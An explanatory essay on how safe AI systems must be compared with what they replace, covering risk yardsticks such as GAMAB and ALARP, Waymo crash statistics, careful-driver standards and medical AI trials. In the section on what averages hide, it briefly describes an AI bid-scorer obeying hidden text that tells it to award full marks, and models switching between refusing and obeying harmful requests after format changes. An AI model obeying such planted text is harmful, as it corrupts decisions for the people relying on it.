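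ALARP can reduce harm over time, because a measure that costs too much today may be affordable in ten years. However, companies usually do the calculation themselves, and PTIL/PSA warns that the principle is hard to make work unless the regulator also controls how they do it.

### Costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis sets no limit on harm. The analyst puts a money value on each expected death, adds the other costs and benefits, and recommends the option with the best total. Haugen and Rausand give $1 million to $15 million as the common range for the value of preventing one death. The Norwegian transport industry has used about 25 million kroner (roughly $2.5 million).

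At $3 million a death, replacing the dispatchers with the AI is worth $340 million a year: $240 million for the 80 deaths it prevents and $100 million in lower running costs. Adding the staff checks would save 25 lives a year, but at $3 million each that benefit is worth $75 million and the checks cost $90 million, so they are not worthwhile. At $4 million a death, the benefit would be $100 million and the checks would be worth adding. The figure used in practice varies fifteenfold, so the analyst's choice of figure can determine whether those 25 lives are saved.

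The method does not keep harm at the incumbent's level or reliably reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty and to harms that are hard to price.

### Why the verdicts differ

The table adds a second country of the same size with better dispatchers, whose mistakes cause only 90 deaths a year. The AI and the savings are the same in both countries.

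| Yardstick | Deaths allowed per year | AI replaces dispatchers who cause 200 deaths | AI replaces dispatchers who cause 90 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the existing system | As many as the dispatchers cause | Pass | Fail |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 100 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.1% of other accident risk | 5 | Fail | Fail |
| One fatal failure per billion hours of operation | Practically none | Fail | Fail |
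| As low as reasonably practicable | At most 1,000, and fewer where practicable | Pass with staff checks | Fail |
| Costs against benefits | No limit | Pass | Pass |

The yardsticks give different results partly because they use different baselines. Under GAMAB, the regulator compares the AI with the dispatchers, so the verdict differs between the two countries. The German rule, the NRC goal and the aviation rate don't take the dispatchers into account, so a regulator using any of them would reject the AI in the first country, even though rejection means 80 more deaths a year. A strict absolute limit protects people only if the regulator also applies it to the old system, or if the old system is already safer than the new one.

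The yardsticks also differ in how they count benefits. In the second country, the AI would save $100 million but cause 30 more deaths, which cost $90 million at the chosen value, so it narrowly passes a cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP, keeping the human dispatchers is itself a safety measure. Its $100 million cost is only slightly more than the value of the lives it saves, so the operator should keep the dispatchers. Adding the staff checks would not make the AI acceptable, because it would still cause five more deaths while saving only $10 million. GAMAB and the three numerical limits do not count savings.

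Finally, the yardsticks differ in whose risk they measure. The French rule covers passengers, staff and bystanders together, while the NRC goal covers people living near a reactor. HSE considers hypothetical people at greatest risk, as well as the risk to society as a whole. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that everyone in the country faces the same risk from a dispatcher's mistakes, which is rarely true of real systems.

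### Showing that an AI system is no worse

Comparing an AI system with whatever it would replace is attractive because many tasks have no agreed measure of a correct answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a claim based on this comparison. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

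Their example is a government pilot in which AI helps review tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and then settle any differences. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The developers gave it the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because it could then have agreed with people merely by copying them.

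Both kinds of pair then scored 200 synthetic bids. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the AI 2.8% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that pairing a human with the AI is no worse and slightly better, and that 2.8% is below an acceptance limit of 5%.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Three per cent of 200 bids is 6, and 2.8% is 5.6, so the results differ by less than one bid. If each bid counts once, chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points in either direction.

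The usual way to support a "no worse" claim is to decide in advance how much worse would still be acceptable, then show with high confidence that the true difference is smaller. Lee and colleagues describe this method, but their example compares the 5% limit with the AI pair's rate rather than with the difference between the pairs. A five-point margin on the difference would have let the AI pair be inconsistent in almost 8% of cases. Showing reliably that the AI pair was no more than one point worse would take several thousand bids.

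Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Two reviewers who both favour large companies will agree with each other and still treat small ones unfairly. An AI that always guessed its human partner's score would never be inconsistent, but it would defeat the purpose of having a second reviewer. The comparison also does not show that the human pair was good enough. Lee and colleagues did not argue for that baseline separately, because the government had already accepted it in its procurement rules.

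### What an average hides

An AI system can make fewer mistakes than people and still make some that no person would. For example, an AI that scores bids might obey hidden text telling it to award full marks, which a human reviewer would ignore. A test on 200 honest bids would not reveal this weakness. Small changes in wording can matter too. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes of format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time.

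A lower average can also conceal harm shifted onto one group, as with driverless cars that often fail to recognise wheelchairs. Suppose that 200,000 people in the first country speak a minority language that the AI often misunderstands:

| | Deaths with human dispatchers | Deaths with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 minority-language speakers | 4 | 30 |
| 9.8 million others | 196 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 120 |

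The AI still passes GAMAB, because the rule applies to the total. Haugen and Rausand point out that the rule allows risks to be distributed differently in the new system. The AI would fail under the British bounds, because the minority's yearly risk has risen from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 6,700, well above the maximum of 1 in 10,000. If the operator sent these callers to human dispatchers, their deaths would fall back to 4 and total deaths would fall to 94.

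An average also doesn't distinguish one rare disaster from many small accidents, so some regulators set separate limits for large accidents. According to Haugen and Rausand, HSE has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

Different kinds of harm are even harder to combine. If an AI system prevents ten injuries but exposes the medical records of 10,000 people, we can't use a yardstick based on deaths to judge whether it is better overall. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for general-purpose AI. They also warn that the total risk can grow unnoticed when developers each choose their own baseline.

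### Who should set the number

In the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments usually define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, contrast this with AI, where developers mostly govern themselves. Norway's offshore oil industry shows one danger of letting companies set their own standards. Regulations there require each operator to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the country's petroleum safety regulator, PTIL/PSA, observes that weak criteria are the right choice from a business perspective.

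Levy and Perl examined the European Union, China and the United States, and argued in April 2026 that no major legal framework for AI defines acceptable risk in numbers. They want a public debate that includes the people a system will affect. A public authority would then set an acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. They consider the choice of rate a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that engineers cannot derive from test results.

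Their claim still appears to be true of general AI laws. The EU AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but does not define that level. The claim is too sweeping for vehicles, though. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, although manufacturers may justify a different one. Britain uses a qualitative standard, that of a careful and competent driver.

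French law applies the "at least equivalent" rule to automated road transport. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) explains how to set numerical safety targets for new systems with no suitable existing system to match. The guide is not binding, but companies that follow it can presume they comply with the rule.

If a numerical limit is set, someone also has to prove that a system meets it. A tester who only counted failures would need about 4.6 billion independent cases without a failure to be 99% confident that an AI fails less than once in a billion cases. Levy and Perl propose a statistical shortcut in which the tester makes small random changes to the inputs, measures how close the system comes to a wrong answer, and estimates the failure rate from those measurements.

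The shortcut assumes that these measurements follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment, but measurements on text with typing errors often don't. It also covers only the range of inputs the authority specified, and it does not test for fairness or deliberate attacks. The emergency-call system could therefore earn a certificate for calls in the majority language while still failing callers who speak other languages.

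## How safe must a self-driving car be compared with a human driver?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began carrying the public in cars with nobody at the wheel in 2020. Its cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. People still disagree about what can be concluded from these comparisons, and about which kind of human driver a self-driving car should have to match.

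### What the crash records show

Comparing the number of reported crashes would make driverless cars look much more dangerous than they are. About half of all crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, while federal rules long required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tried to correct for this. They took the reports that companies filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents in which a person was driving. They read descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each to the police, ignoring damage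 to the cars' expensive sensors. Only 159 met that standard, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over their first 50 million or so driverless miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo did not yet use.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
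|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means very little, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over the same distance. The San Francisco result may understate Waymo's advantage. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, but the human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, where driving may be easier.

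Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of the driverless Waymo crashes that belonged in the count, the true rate would be 2.56 crashes per million miles, 37% below the human rate.

Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer crashes that injured someone. Part of the reason is that the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. If crashes of empty Waymos had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury instead of 21. That would be 0.58 per million miles, still about a third of the human rate of 1.71.

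Waymo's own figures, updated in September 2026, cover more than five times the distance. By the end of June its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries (82% fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, which implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. In Austin, where its cars have now driven 21 million miles, they had 84% fewer crashes with injuries.

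Waymo has an interest in the safety results it publishes, and some of its choices affect them. It raised the human injury figure to allow for crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures also leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars are newer than most, but this probably explains little of the difference. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

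No one can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars but could not say whether this was better or worse than human driving. They want every company to report its mileage by month and place, and the government to keep one clear record of each crash. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Any rule that requires cars to be safer than human drivers will be hard to enforce until reporting improves.

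### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet of cars kills people at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it kills nobody in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. If the fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that its death rate is below 3/*n*.

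*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

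They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its rate more precisely or to show an improvement:

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
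| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last row gives the distance a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough.

There is now strong evidence that, on city streets in good weather, Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers do. Waymo has driven much further than the 161 million miles needed to detect a 20% reduction, and it reports a reduction about four times that size. IIHS's smaller count and insurance claims support this finding. So does the number of crashes in which airbags inflated, a measure that does not depend on whether anyone was in the Waymo.

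We can't yet say the same about deaths. Waymo's total is just short of the 275-million-mile threshold, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, so it does not report deaths separately.

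The available figures suggest, but don't prove, that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would come to about 6 over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse should include any fatal ones, unless the company could not get the police report. Even if all 3 were fatal, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have 3 or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

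Simulations point in the same direction. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the test itself, and old crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

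These calculations also assume that the cars and the conditions stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant agreed with the engineer Phil Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong. Waymo keeps changing its software and entering new cities, so miles driven by last year's version in Phoenix are weaker evidence about this year's version in a snowstorm. The calculations are still useful as a minimum distance, because a company that hasn't driven far enough to prove its claim under ideal assumptions has even weaker evidence under real conditions.

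### Releasing cars early or waiting

Nobody can prove beforehand that self-driving cars will cause fewer deaths than human drivers, so regulators have to decide how much improvement to wait for. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models this choice by comparing a policy of releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

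Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that researchers ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when self-driving cars arrive, how fast people adopt them and how quickly they improve. In the long term, waiting to release the cars never led to fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios.

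The result depends heavily on cars improving faster once they are on the road, which RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* gives as the reason for releasing them sooner. In an example much cruder than RAND's model, human drivers alone would cause 36,000 deaths a year. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers do a fifth of all driving, they save 720 lives a year, or 7,200 in ten years. If the cars later become 75% safer than human drivers and do half of all driving, they save 13,500 lives a year. Most of the benefit of an early start therefore comes from reaching the later stage sooner. But if a bad early crash made the whole industry reach that stage a year later, the delay would lead to more deaths than ten years of early use had prevented.

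Later events give some support to both parts of this example. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the self-driving programmes at Uber and Cruise. Waymo's cars, however, became much safer than human drivers without being widely used. An earlier study found that they had 55% fewer crashes after only 7.1 million driverless miles, and even Waymo's present total is less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. The company had also learned from years of simulation and driving with a person ready to take over.

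If other companies can do the same, there is less reason to accept cars that are only 10% safer, because companies can learn much of what they need from small fleets. But Waymo's experience doesn't support waiting for near-perfection. Once a car is twice as safe as the average driver, keeping it off the road until it is ten times as safe will lead to more deaths unless the wait is very short.

### Average, careful or faultless

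The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Machines don't have these problems, so a self-driving car that only matches the average is not necessarily driving well. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland reviewed self-driving cars, they proposed three possible standards. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much. The table compares the standards with Waymo's American record.

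| Standard | What it asks | Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average human driver | Less harm than present traffic causes | Met for injuries, unproven for deaths |
| As safe as a competent and careful driver | Driving like someone who is skilled, sober and attentive | Probably met for injuries |
| As safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident | No crashes that are the car's fault | Not met |

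Waymo fails the strictest standard. Teoh and colleagues judged that its car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly to 5 more. Almost any large fleet would fail if regulators applied the standard literally. A car could also pass it and still be dangerous. For example, it might brake so abruptly that other drivers keep running into it, even if the law blames those drivers.

The middle standard is harder to measure because nobody records how many miles careful people drive, but a rough estimate is possible. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If these crashes did not overlap, 46.5% involved none of the three. Assuming that people do most of their driving sober, alert and attentive, their fatal crash rate at those times is roughly half the average. A careful driver would also avoid speeding,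 so the true standard may be somewhat stricter. In some surveys, people wanted self-driving cars to be 4 to 5 times as safe as human drivers, which is considerably stricter than this estimate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the safety principles for self-driving cars to aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and to aim to make the roads safer overall. In June 2026 the government proposed to set the standard at "equivalent" rather than higher. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets out the proposal, gives three main reasons: a careful and competent driver is already safer than an average one, nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and a higher standard would probably delay the cars and their benefits, partly because it would go beyond the international rules.

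Some people who responded to an earlier request for evidence thought that matching a careful driver was too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired. The objection is fair if making the cars safer would cost little. But a company held to that standard can still be required to fix a known fault, and Britain plans to monitor the cars every year after they go on the road.

*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the purpose and method of six public workshops that the department also commissioned. Participants learned about the subject and discussed it before giving their views. They moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than that of the average driver. They also found the phrase ambiguous. Most described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards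 and choosing a suitable speed, rather than crash rates. One suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark, and others liked the idea.

The draft follows the same approach. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early and behaving predictably. The government rejected a numerical target because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one, and because crash records come too late to help decide whether to authorise a new car. It expects careful behaviour to produce good results. That is plausible, but a car could pass every driving test and still have a rare fault, so the yearly monitoring matters as much as the tests.

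One of the principles is that the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which would protect groups such as wheelchair users. Another is that companies comparing their cars with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If regulators enforce this, a company could not meet the standard just by beating an average that includes drunk drivers.

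Other authorities are trying to define the careful driver. A draft United Nations regulation would require self-driving systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". It would also require manufacturers to run a safety management system and present a structured safety case. The British government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority has proposed a more demanding definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

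American legislators have been considering a looser comparison. In May 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, which includes rules for self-driving trucks and buses. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one driven by a human (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). That human could be an average driver or a careful one, and the two may differ in safety by a factor of about two. The bill would also require a human operator on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children.

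The bill would shift the burden of proof for these vehicles to the manufacturer, which American law has not usually done for road vehicles. Passenger cars would need a separate law. In June 2026, the parties in committee still had not agreed on the leading bill for those cars, the SELF DRIVE Act.

The careful driver seems the best of these standards for deciding whether to allow a new self-driving car on the road. A company can keep every car free of the lapses caused by drink and distraction at little extra cost, so it is reasonable to expect this. Waymo's record suggests that the standard is achievable, so requiring it need not delay the technology for decades.

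### When one incident changes the rules

Regulators rarely wait for millions of miles of data before they act. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Federal regulators later fined it $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

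A single injury is poor evidence about a fleet's average safety. But the crash showed the software could drive on with a person under the car, and any other Cruise vehicle might have done the same. The incomplete reports were also a good reason to suspend the company, because regulators depend on companies for nearly all their information about driverless crashes.

Regulators treated Waymo less severely when its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases in the autumn of 2025 and said they continued after a software update. No child was hurt. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo recalled its software in December to correct the problem, but its cars stayed on the road.

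A self-driving car that passes a stopped school bus does not affect the crash rate unless it hits someone. But a careful driver would not pass the bus, and every car with the same software may do it. Waiting for the danger to appear in crash statistics would mean waiting for several children to be hit. A standard based on behaviour can catch a fault like this much earlier than one based on injuries.

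In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The National Transportation Safety Board and NHTSA both opened investigations.

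Waymo's comparison may be correct, but it covers only how quickly a human would have braked once the child appeared. A careful driver passing a school when children are arriving might already have been going slower than 17 mph. Regulators therefore have to judge how the car approached the danger as well as how it reacted.

These cases support a response between ignoring single incidents and banning a fleet after each one. An incident deserves a strong response if it reveals a fault that many cars share, or if the company cannot fix the fault quickly or hides what happened. Otherwise, a regulator can investigate while the cars keep running, as the American agencies did after the crash in Santa Monica.

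### Is the human record too low a bar?

State highway safety officials worry more that regulators will be too strict. In GHSA's statement on the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins called for "progress, not perfection" and compared driverless cars with seat belts and airbags, which also had to earn the public's trust. He wanted officials to judge the cars on data from millions of miles and not overreact to "a single viral video".

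Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* takes the opposite view of the same study, arguing that being safer than human drivers is not much of an achievement when they kill so many people, and that cities should invest in public transport instead. It cites the researcher Todd Litman's figure that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a driverless car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers.

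The right comparison depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. Suppose that, compared with a human-driven car, a driverless taxi is 80% safer for its passengers and a bus is 90% safer. Someone who switches from a bus to the taxi doubles their risk, while someone who switches from a car cuts theirs by 80%. On these figures, passengers as a group would be worse off only if about nine in ten of them had come from buses. The 80% is an assumption, because Waymo has not yet proved a reduction in deaths.

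Streetsblog also points out that driverless taxis add traffic, citing a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving around empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. This is a good reason to worry about congestion, but it hardly changes the safety comparison. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive five times as far as the cars they replace to cause as many.

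The arguments for public transport therefore mainly support spending more on it, not keeping driverless cars from people who would otherwise drive. A city can spend more on public transport and still allow driverless cars, though it may need to limit or charge for trips without passengers if driverless taxis start to slow the buses down.

The human benchmark will become less useful as driverless cars spread. A new company might offer a car that causes 10% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would have satisfied Kalra and Groves's more permissive policy. That car would prevent injuries when it replaced human driving but add them when it took customers from Waymo, whose rate is much lower. Based on Waymo's own figures, the new car would increase injuries overall if more than about 12% of its miles replaced Waymo's. Regulators who still compare new cars only with human drivers could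 therefore approve cars that make the roads more dangerous.

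## Should medical AI and chatbots be compared with a professional or with the help people would otherwise get?

A driverless taxi usually replaces a human-driven car or a bus, but someone who asks an AI about a worrying rash might otherwise have seen a dermatologist or an overworked family doctor, searched the web, or done nothing. The AI's advice can be much worse than a dermatologist's and still be much better than no advice.

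Many people have no realistic chance of seeing a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says up to 500,000 people in that state lack adequate access to mental health care. Surveys about acceptable medical error usually use a professional's performance as the benchmark, so they reveal little about how much error people without access to a professional should accept.

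### When an AI that errs more than a doctor reduces harm

In an invented example, people with a serious but treatable infection ask an AI what to do. Of those who rely on the AI, 15% suffer lasting harm, compared with 5% of those who see a doctor and 40% of those who get no help. At first the AI has 1,000 users, 800 of whom would otherwise have got no help. The service then becomes popular with people who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

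| Users who would have got no help | Users who would have seen a doctor | People harmed without the AI | People harmed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 330 | 150 |
| 800 | 1,000 | 370 | 270 |
| 800 | 2,000 | 420 | 420 |
| 800 | 3,000 | 470 | 570 |

The AI makes three times as many harmful mistakes as a doctor in every row, but it reduces harm if fewer than about 71% of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. That threshold is (40 − 15) / (40 − 5), the reduction in harmful mistakes from using the AI instead of getting no help, divided by the reduction from seeing a doctor instead of getting no help.

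A company can reduce harm without making the AI more accurate. Suppose that in the last row the AI persuades half of the 3,000 people who could see a doctor to see one anyway. The number harmed falls from 570 to 420, which is fewer than the 470 harmed without the AI. But the mix of users can also get worse over time. If insurers stop paying for doctor visits because the AI is cheaper, more of its users will be people who would once have seen a doctor.

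An AI can also be worse than no help. Some people who get no help go to hospital when they feel worse, and an AI that wrongly reassures them may keep them at home. If 45% of people who relied on the AI suffered lasting harm, the AI would increase harm even if none of its users could see a doctor.

### What trials have found

The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. A program called AI Consult reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. The officer has to read the alert but can ignore the advice.

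*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the program. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the program.

Those figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without AI. Most patients recovered anyway. In follow-up calls, 4.3% of patients in the group without AI and 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

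Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, assigning 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of the 353 patients saw an officer with AI, while at another only 90 of 675 did. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. That range is equivalent to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

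The trial therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely, but a small benefit is still possible. That could be worth having, since the model cost only four cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, which is the middle estimate, preventing each failure would cost $8 in model fees.

Reviewers did not attribute any hospital stay or death in the trial to AI Consult. If they would have recognised every case, this result among the 4,693 patients in the AI group gives about 95% confidence that the program seriously harms fewer than 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that measuring modest differences in hospital stays and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

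The officers may also have limited what the program could achieve, since a human who makes the final decision can reject good advice as well as bad. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

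Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Penda officer credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The program may have helped that child a great deal, but one such case is no better evidence of its average effect than one harmful mistake would be.

Penda's trial tested an AI that helped a trained person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing AI that patients use alone in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three AI models, while others used whatever source they would normally use at home. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than the comparison group.

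Testing an AI by itself can therefore greatly exaggerate how much it helps. However, the study's participants were not ill, and the models it tested are now old. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* cites the study and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. That advice is sensible for someone who can call a nurse, but less helpful to someone whose only alternative is a search engine, which served participants no better than the chatbots did.

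More recent trials don't always include a group without AI. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a US trial that ran until May 2026, compared a specialised AI with a plain chatbot. That design can show which prepares patients better for an appointment, but not whether either is better than no AI.

### Utah loosens oversight in stages

Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that temporarily waive some state rules. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI can prescribe acne treatments to new patients. Its chief executive, Luis Wenus, said AI matters most when it helps people "get care they otherwise would not receive" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion, have agreements that cover only prescription renewals.

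| Pilot | Physician approves each prescription first | Physician reviews each one afterwards | Later oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A sample, plus every side effect or referral to a physician |
| Doctronic, about 190 common medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | AI calls a clinician when its rules require |
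| Legion, psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | A random sample each month |

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that Nolla's final sample is 10% of prescriptions a month. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first stage and more than 99% in its second.

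Utah thus justifies the pilots partly on the grounds that people lack care, but tests them against physicians. This is cautious, but it can't establish whether the pilots reduce harm overall. To find that out, the state would also need to know how many of Nolla's users would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, bought an over-the-counter cream or left their acne untreated.

Even if none of Nolla's first 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the state can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm and which patients can stop using, but it is much weaker evidence for heart medicines.

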